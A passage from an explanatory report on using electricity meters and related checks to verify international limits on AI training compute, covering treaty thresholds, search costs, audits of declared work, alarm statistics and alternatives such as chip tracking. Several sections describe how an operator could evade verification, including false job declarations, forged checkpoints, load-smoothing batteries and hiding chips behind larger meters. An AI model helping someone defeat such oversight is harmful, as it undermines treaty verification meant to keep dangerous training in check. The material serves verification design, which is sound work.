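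The remaining proposals, by Aguirre, Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues, do not include this kind of search for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues would use power meters only at declared sites.

Four of the eight proposals set compute thresholds. The last column shows the average electrical load of a training run at the threshold if the operator spread it over two years, under the same H100 assumptions as before.

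| Proposal | Searches by electricity use? | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Average load over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Yes | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 52 kW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No | 10^25 FLOP | not set | 520 kW |
| *A Narrow Path* | Yes | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 52 MW |
| Aguirre | No | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 52 MW |

The usefulness of an electricity search depends largely on the threshold. An outside observer has a good chance of noticing an unconcealed 52 MW site, but 52 kW is an ordinary load for a medium-sized business.

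*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI draft, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would look for existing chips by combining power monitoring with supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

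At monitored facilities, the coalition would first determine whether chips were training models or running existing ones. Kimpson and colleagues found in simulations that a site meter may help, but the draft initially relies on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips.

A meter would also suit a simpler task in the draft, which is checking that chips stay switched off. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if inspectors could not establish what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Even an idle server with eight H100s draws 1.86 kW, so inspectors could easily tell from a meter whether a server was on. The verifier would still have to make sure that no other cable supplied the chips.

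### Searching a country for groups of 16 chips

Parshall examined whether US electricity data could help enforce the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit. He estimates that a 16-chip site would draw about 26 kW, assuming the less efficient cooling of an ordinary building. That is about as much as 20 homes use, so the site would be very conspicuous on a household meter.

On a business meter, the best clue is the load factor, the average load divided by the peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while that of chips training around the clock is close to 1. In a sample of 796 metered buildings with average loads above 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If that share held for the roughly 492,000 such buildings in the United States, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit. A model of the country's buildings suggests that the number is below ten.

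An operator could avoid this check by putting the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the business would need to use at least five times as much electricity as the chips, and estimates that 235,000 US sites qualify. Inspectors would then have to visit some of them at random. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of *k* hidden groups among *N* possible hosts, the number of visits is roughly

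N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

The search gets easier as the violation gets larger, because the operator has to hide more groups. To complete 10^26 FLOP in two years, an operator would need about 131 groups of 16 chips. The formula gives about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

For 10^25 FLOP, the operator would need only 13 groups, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. Parshall does not calculate the figure for 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins. On his assumptions, two groups would be enough, and inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year. These figures also depend on inspectors always recognizing the chips when they visit the right building.

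Sensors on the grid could narrow the search. On Caltech's campus electrical network, which has meters at several levels, a sudden 26 kW change would be five to seven times as large as the usual background variation, even during the day. However, an operator could avoid such a change by starting the chips gradually.

Parshall's results apply to a government that searches its own country and trusts its meter data. Under a treaty between rivals, a suspected state might control the utilities and could falsify their records. The other side would need its own sensors on the grid, or an independent way to check the records. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

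### Accounting for the work at a declared site

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed plan for using meters at declared sites. The plan is one of six largely independent layers of verification in their report, and they designed it for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. As in a financial audit, the operator has to account for nearly all of its computing.

1. **Declare the sites.** The operator lists its data centres and chips. Inspectors check each building, ideally from construction onwards, for hidden rooms, unmetered generators and power cables that bypass the meters.
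2. **Install the sensors.** The two sides agree on a design, and the verifier installs power meters in packaging that shows signs of tampering.
3. **Declare the work.** The operator reports the code, data and results of each job. For training, the report includes the checkpoints.
4. **Repeat samples of it.** The verifier picks random pairs of consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the results. For inference, the verifier reruns a random sample of prompts.
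5. **Estimate what the work needed.** The verifier calculates how many chip-hours or operations the confirmed work should have taken.
6. **Compare that with the meters.** Any large remainder could be hidden compute.

The fourth step takes place on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to secure. The verifier supplies and runs the machines, so the operator cannot rig them. The operator supervises their use and controls what information leaves the building, so the verifier cannot steal the model. Other parts of the plan, such as tracking chips from the factory, deal with undeclared sites.

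Baker and colleagues consider it too coarse to classify work only as training or inference. A treaty might allow some training but require safety tests before a company releases the model. To enforce that rule, the verifier has to know which model the operator trained and with what data.

### Catching false declarations

Repeating samples of the declared work matters because a false declaration could make the meter readings look normal. An operator could run a permitted job once, claim to have run it ten times, and use the remaining chip-hours for something else. It could also add pointless calculations to the declared code and never perform them. The verifier could look for near-identical jobs and search the code for calculations that don't affect the result. Baker and colleagues expect the second check to be harder.

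Rerunning a sample of the declared training doesn't always expose a forgery. The declared training code might only copy finished parameters that the operator had hidden in the data. The operator could also join records from several runs and present them as one. Random samples would probably miss the few places where the records join, so the verifier would need a test that takes little enough computation to run on the whole record.

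One defence is to start training from random parameters and use the data in a random order, with the operator controlling neither, so that it can't arrange the data in advance to produce a particular result. Another is to test whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data unusually well, as a genuine one should. Baker and colleagues note that testing of these defences has been limited. A fixed random order is also impossible in much reinforcement learning, because the model produces new training data during training.

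Rerunning a computation may not give exactly the same result, even if the operator is honest. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. For inference, the operator could avoid most of the problem by using whole numbers, which chips can add in any order without rounding. For training, the verifier would probably have to allow small differences.

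### Comparing the work with the readings

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to carry out the last two steps. The simplest is their chip-hour count, which depends on the utilization the verifier assumes.

Suppose 100,000 H100s are active for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and the verifier confirms work totaling 8×10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, that work would take 56 million chip-hours. The remaining 16 million chip-hours would be enough for about 2.3×10^25 FLOP. That gap could be acceptable for a month under a treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP, but it is 23 times the limit in the MIRI draft. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would have to account for 99% of the chip-hours.

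The verifier could instead estimate the total number of operations from the power reading:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × η(t) dt

P(t) is the power at each moment and η(t) is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. The declared work should account for

declared operations × (operations performed / useful operations)

The ratio allows for results that a chip recalculates instead of storing. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so recalculating the whole forward pass raises the total from three units to four, a ratio of 4/3. If the verifier allowed this ratio and the operator secretly avoided recalculation, a quarter of the operations could be hidden work. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a cap on the ratio. A cap of 1 would rule out such hidden work but make training less efficient for honest operators.

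The greater difficulty is η, because the operator can change how much energy each operation uses. Kimpson and colleagues later found that this lets the operator hide a lot of work unless the verifier has much more information than the meter provides.

In the remaining option, the verifier compares power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce, and counts only the chip-hours that match. Kimpson has since tested a related method on a single chip. At full scale, an operator might find a way to complete the job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern, and use the time saved for hidden work.

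Baker and colleagues list four main problems that researchers still have to solve for this layer:

- tests that expose code and data designed to fool the repeated samples
- models that predict the best possible utilization of a cluster and the power pattern of a given job
- sensors suitable for the task, whether new or existing
- server enclosures that an operator cannot open undetected.

The plan also needs trusted clusters that both sides accept. Baker and colleagues found that most of these problems were receiving little or no work as of early 2025.

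### Where to put the meters and who should own them

More meters give a more accurate result but intrude further on the operator. For 100,000 H100s in eight-chip servers, the choices look like this:

| Position | Meters | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Supply to the whole site | A few | The verifier has to subtract cooling and other equipment |
| Supply to each server | 12,500 | Inspectors have to check thousands of seals |
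| Supply to each chip | 100,000 | The operator may need to change the server's design |

Metering each rack would be a compromise between metering the whole site and metering individual servers. At any of these levels, the verifier could measure continuously or take readings at random times, so that the operator could not pause hidden work just before each reading.

In Kimpson and colleagues' plan, the verifier owns the meter, so the operator has reason to worry that it contains a microphone, a transmitter or something that could damage the servers. Baker and colleagues suggest that all countries use the same simple, published design, and that operators watch the factory assemble the meters, scan each one and take apart a random sample. If 1% of the meters contained a hidden device, taking apart 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The operator could also keep the meters off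 the internet.

The verifier worries instead that the operator will tamper with the meters. To prevent this, the verifier could buy parts from suppliers it trusts, seal the meters and return to inspect a random sample of the seals.

Much of this follows the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency checks a facility's design during construction and uses cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. Its inspectors read the records of monitoring devices on site, under the owner's supervision. Baker and colleagues would let data-centre owners examine a random sample of the meters, another idea they take from the IAEA.

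An international body like the IAEA might be a more acceptable verifier than a rival government, because operators would have less reason to fear spying. But it would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services.

The two sides would also have to decide whether to publish the software that analyses the readings. Publishing it could help outside experts find mistakes, but an operator could also study it to look for ways to evade it. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some of the tests secret.

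### Calibrating the system

Electricity meters are easy to calibrate. Parshall compared two ordinary electricity meters on either side of a transformer at Caltech. Each had a rated accuracy of 0.5%, but they agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. If two meters on a 130 MW supply agreed as closely, comparing their readings could reveal a secret connection between them drawing as little as about 26 kW, rather than the 1.3 MW that their ratings suggest. This would be sensitive enough to detect a group of 16 chips, although nobody has shown that meters at such a large site would agree this well.

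Establishing what the declared work should look like is much harder. If the verifier records that work running on the operator's chips, the recordings have to cover several days. In an exploratory check, Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of declared inference, and it wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

The verifier also has to test the alarm with training that resembles what an operator might hide. Contaminated recordings made Kimpson's software miss one hidden run entirely, but it still detected more than 99% of ordinary training. A test using only ordinary training would therefore have missed this failure.

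Kimpson compares the problem to inspecting nuclear warheads against a template, a warhead that serves as the standard for the others. This kind of inspection works only if inspectors can be sure the template is genuine.

The verifier could avoid recording on the operator's chips by running the declared work on its own chips. But it might have to use the same model, and a manufacturer helping the operator could have built in hidden functions. To check for this, the verifier could have the operator adapt the code to run on another supplier's hardware. It could also simulate the chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much as using the chip, so it would be practical only for very small tests.

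### What a power trace gives away

Even a meter on the whole site could reveal commercial secrets. In the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model, the site drew 130 MW and each training step took 3.8 seconds. A rival who read both numbers from a power trace could work out that each step used about 490 megajoules, enough for roughly 1.5×10^20 operations. Dividing the operations by six gives the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in each batch, so a rival who knew either number could estimate the other. The trace would also show how long the run lasted and how often it failed.

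Electricity readings from a military site could reveal different secrets. If an intelligence agency used a data centre to analyse intercepted messages, a sudden rise in power use at night could show that the agency was responding to a crisis. Probes that took faster readings from individual chips could reveal much more.

The simplest way to keep an operator's work private is to release less data. For compute accounting, the verifier might need only the total energy or the number of active chip-hours. A computer at the site could analyse the readings for the rhythm of a training run and release only the result. Baker and colleagues describe results ranging from a single yes-or-no answer on compliance to details that let human auditors design further tests. More detail makes it easier to investigate a suspicious result but also reveals more about the operator's work.

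Alternatively, the full record could stay at the site, stored in a way that prevents later changes. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* for data entering and leaving a data centre. Devices on the network cables calculate a hash of the data, a short code that would change if anyone altered the original. An auditor can later demand part of the original data and check it against the hash.

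*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from MIRI, likewise has the operator commit to its records before the verifier chooses random samples. It adds safeguards such as repeating calculations on several kinds of trusted hardware and wiping the memory.

The meter could send out a hash of its power readings each day, and the operator would hand over the readings themselves only for a disputed period. The hash would keep the operator from changing the readings later without being detected, but it wouldn't help if the meter had recorded false readings.

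Some ways of protecting secrets would make verification harder. An operator could use batteries to smooth the site's load and conceal the length of each training step, but that would also hide the regular power fluctuations that the verifier needs to see. A treaty would have to specify which equipment operators may install between the chips and the meter.

### Funding and tests

Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for tamper-resistant devices that would monitor or restrict AI chips, and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for governance features in AI hardware more broadly. Neither sum was specifically for power meters. Kimpson ran his single-chip experiment on an H200 with current sensors from Amodo Design, a company that offers such equipment for AI security research.

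Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test a more complete system. The company would build it, and a government-funded institute would try to defeat it, for example by falsifying power readings. Lucid Computing would not see the test plan in advance, and the two sides would agree beforehand on how to publish the results, including any failures.

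One target is to estimate how much computation an H100 performs from its power use, to within 10%. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s training continuously for a month, a 10% error is about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's limit. The target is also defined for benchmark tests, so meeting it would not show how large the error could become if an operator chose data that made each operation use less energy.

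## What is a power alarm worth alongside other evidence?

A power alarm usually gives a verifier a reason to investigate a site, but it doesn't prove a violation. Its value depends heavily on how many honest sites run work whose power use looks like training. When violations are rare, even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms.

### How likely is an alarm to be right?

Bayes' rule gives the probability:

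chance that an alarm is right = (p × d) / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of sites in violation, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose a verifier has meters at 500 sites, and one site is secretly training a model. In simulations of a day's monitoring, Kimpson and colleagues caught 87% of runs that used their best disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. At those rates, the verifier can expect 0.87 correct alarms and 0.5 false ones, so about 64% of alarms would be correct.

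If 5% of the compliant sites, or about 25, run a permitted load whose training-like rhythm always triggers the test, an alarm is right only about 3% of the time. Batch inference might be such a load.

| Compliant sites with a look-alike load | Expected correct alarms | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 0.87 | 1.0 | 47% |
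| 1% | 0.87 | 5.5 | 14% |
| 5% | 0.87 | 25.4 | 3% |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has published a count of how many real sites run such loads, and that number matters more here than the test's accuracy. In the 5% case, even if a test caught every violation and never raised an alarm by chance, only 4% of its alarms would be correct.

The example also assumes that someone is cheating. If there were only a 10% chance that any of the 500 sites was in violation, the 64% would fall to 15% and the 3% to 0.3%.

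The absence of an alarm is evidence against a violation. In the first example, it lowers the chance that a particular site is in violation from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 3,800.

If the verifier restarts the test every day, 500 honest sites will produce a chance false alarm about every two days. Waiting for a second alarm from the same site within a week would remove nearly all of these, provided that errors on different days are independent. False alarms from look-alike loads would remain, because those loads would trigger the test again the next day.

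### Searching for one undeclared site

The odds are worse when the verifier has only ordinary electricity records. If a country has 5,000 large industrial customers with flat loads, and one is a hidden data centre, a customer flagged for its flat load has a 0.02% chance of being the data centre.

Suppose satellite images show suspicious cooling equipment at 90% of data centres and 2% of the other sites. About 101 of the 5,000 sites would remain, each with a 0.9% chance of being the right one. The images would still be useful, because inspectors could visit 101 sites much more easily than 5,000.

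If the operator hid its cooling equipment well enough to cut the 90% to 30%, the list would be about as long but would probably not include the hidden site.

### What to do after an alarm

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in stages, starting with the least intrusive. The table applies this idea to the 26 or so alarms in the 5% example. The percentages in the second and third columns are invented to show how the odds could change.

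| Step | Violating sites that still look suspicious | Compliant sites that still look suspicious | Expected sites left | Chance that a remaining site is in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power alarm | – | – | 26 | 3% |
| Ask for an explanation | 90% | 50% | 13.5 | 6% |
| Compare the readings with job logs | 90% | 20% | 3.2 | 22% |
| Add a closer meter | 90% | 20% | 1.1 | 56% |
| Inspect the site and rerun its work | 95% | 1% | 0.6 | 99% |

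Each step multiplies the odds of a violation by the second column divided by the third. Comparing logs, for example, multiplies them by 4.5.

After an alarm, the operator can be asked for an explanation, and might attribute the power pattern to a power controller or a large batch of inference. Baker and colleagues point to the standing expert commissions that arms-control treaties have used to settle such questions. A dishonest operator would probably have an explanation ready, so hearing one only slightly changes the odds that the alarm came from a training run.

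The verifier compares the power data with the operator's logs, checking whether the rhythm in the power draw started, changed and stopped when the logs say a job did. The comparison is more convincing if the operator had to commit to its records before it knew about the alarm.

Meters on individual switchboards could show whether the rhythm comes from one piece of equipment or from the whole cluster. But if batch inference makes the whole cluster's power rise and fall, running the same rhythm test closer to the chips will produce the same false alarm. A faster probe, used to check for the optimizer update, would provide new evidence.

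Inspectors can look for undeclared equipment and rerun samples of the declared work. Baker and colleagues propose widening access to confidential code gradually, starting with the operator's own employees. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency sometimes responds to unclear findings by remeasuring a site's nuclear material, which is slow and expensive. The prospect of such an investigation gives operators a reason to keep good records.

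Each step can also clear a guilty site. In the table, the chance of catching the violator falls from 87% after the alarm to 60% after the inspection. A verifier should therefore keep monitoring sites it has cleared and inspect some of them at random.

Baker and colleagues also consider making the operator switch off its chips during an investigation. They price an H100 at $30,000, so a cluster of 100,000 costs $3 billion. If the chips last four years, each idle day wastes about $2 million. Shutting down 26 such sites to stop one violation would waste about $53 million a day, so it makes more sense to wait until other evidence has narrowed the list of sites.

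If the site belongs to a cloud company, the verifier also has to work out whether the company or its customer is responsible. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies to report violations. A prompt report would suggest that the customer acted alone, while a failure to report would suggest that the company was involved.

### When separate checks fail together

Suppose a disguised run has a 13% chance of escaping the power test and a 50% chance of escaping a second test. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, the run has a 6.5% chance of escaping both.

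Power meters and chip software come close to this ideal. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's hardware security technologies. An operator who exploited such a flaw might forge a chip's logs, but the forgery would not change the current flowing into the chip. Likewise, a battery that hid the rhythm from a site meter would not change the chip's logs.

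A false declaration can defeat several checks at once. Suppose the operator declares a period free of training, and the verifier uses that period to calibrate both tests. If there is a 10% chance that the operator secretly trained during that period and made both tests useless, the chance of escaping both rises from 6.5% to about 16%. Adding more tests calibrated on the same period could not reduce that chance below 10%.

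The limit on hidden compute that Kimpson and colleagues calculated also holds only if the declaration is true. Comparing the readings with the operator's logs would not expose a false declaration if the logs described the same fictitious job. Rerunning samples of the work is a better check because it tests the declaration itself.

The verifier must also decide whether to act on an alarm from either test or only when both raise one. Suppose the second test catches half of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites, independently of the power test. In the 5% example, acting on either alarm would catch 94% of violations, but only 3% of the flagged sites would be in violation. Requiring both alarms would raise that share to 63% but catch only 44% of violations. Acting on either alarm therefore makes sense when follow-up is cheap, but requiring both is better if the response would be expensive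 or hostile.

Extra checks at declared sites don't help find undeclared ones. If a verifier has a 99% chance of catching a violation at a declared site but only a 50% chance of finding an undeclared site, a careful cheat will build an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part.

### Power compared with other methods

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Access needed | Cost | Readiness |
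|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site power meter | The meter's seals and the calibration | Every power cable into the site | Low for a few meters | Meters exist, but nobody has published a test of the detector on a real cluster |
| Chip tracking | Factory records, checked by inspecting random samples of chips | Factories and data centres | Continuing checks over each chip's life | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold |
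| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined | Links between servers or chips, and any encryption keys | High, possibly one device per chip | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Inspections | That inspectors visit the right buildings and recognize what they see | Entry to buildings | Staff time and disruption to the operator | Long experience from nuclear arms control |
| Whistleblowers | That someone who knows will report it | Private meetings with employees | Low | Could start soon, but effectiveness is uncertain |

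Chip tracking depends less on the size of a site than power monitoring does, which is an important advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need, and that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. A verifier could follow new chips from these few companies' factories even if users later installed them in small groups. Power monitoring could help find chips that left the factory before tracking began.

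Network taps record the data that chips exchange, so they provide much more detail about the work than a site meter does. They would also be much harder to install, because a precise system might need a tap for each chip. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024 alone.

Whistleblowers can reveal both a forbidden training run and an attempt to tamper with a meter. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government could choose a small, loyal team, which would be easier to assemble if AI systems did more of the research.

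To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that operators regularly send many employees to private meetings in a building the verifier controls, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something.

### What researchers think power monitoring is worth

In their paper on detecting training, Kimpson and colleagues call power metering a "promising part of compute verification" that does not require trust in the operator. Their best argument is that the operator can change the load but not the meter's readings, and that the most effective disguise they tested nearly doubled the computing needed for training. But the verifier has to interpret those readings. To set the alarm threshold, it needs either recordings it knows contain no training or artificial comparison traces generated from the site's own readings.

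They also contrast power meters with network taps, which they say depend on hardware that the operator controls. But Baker, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier proposed taps that both sides would examine and protect against tampering. Power meters may still be simpler to secure, but such taps could also work without requiring anyone to trust the operator's hardware.

Koopmanschap and Barten see electricity records mainly as a complement to satellite and aerial images in the search for undeclared sites. They reason that the two sources are independent, so each can expose a site that the other misses. But they say power monitoring needs a utility's cooperation, which a hostile state could refuse.

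A state could reduce that dependence by spying or using its own grid sensors. The two searches are also only partly independent. A cryptocurrency mine can have both a flat load and large cooling equipment, so it might cause a false alarm in both. An operator determined to hide a site could try to evade both by disguising the building and generating its own power.

Baker and colleagues give power a narrower role at declared sites. They think sensors outside the chips are most useful when a small share of undeclared computing would be acceptable, probably in the early years of an agreement. As chips and training methods improve, that small share could become enough to train a dangerous model. They add that better defences against harmful AI could keep such checks useful for longer by raising the amount of computing needed to cause harm. In their paper on hidden compute, Kimpson and colleagues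 found that power alone limits hidden work only weakly, which supports this caution.

That objection applies more to measuring the amount of computing than to recognizing training by the rhythm of its power use. Baker and colleagues say that a simple distinction between training and inference is too coarse for most rules but could be enough to exclude inference when a rule covers only training.
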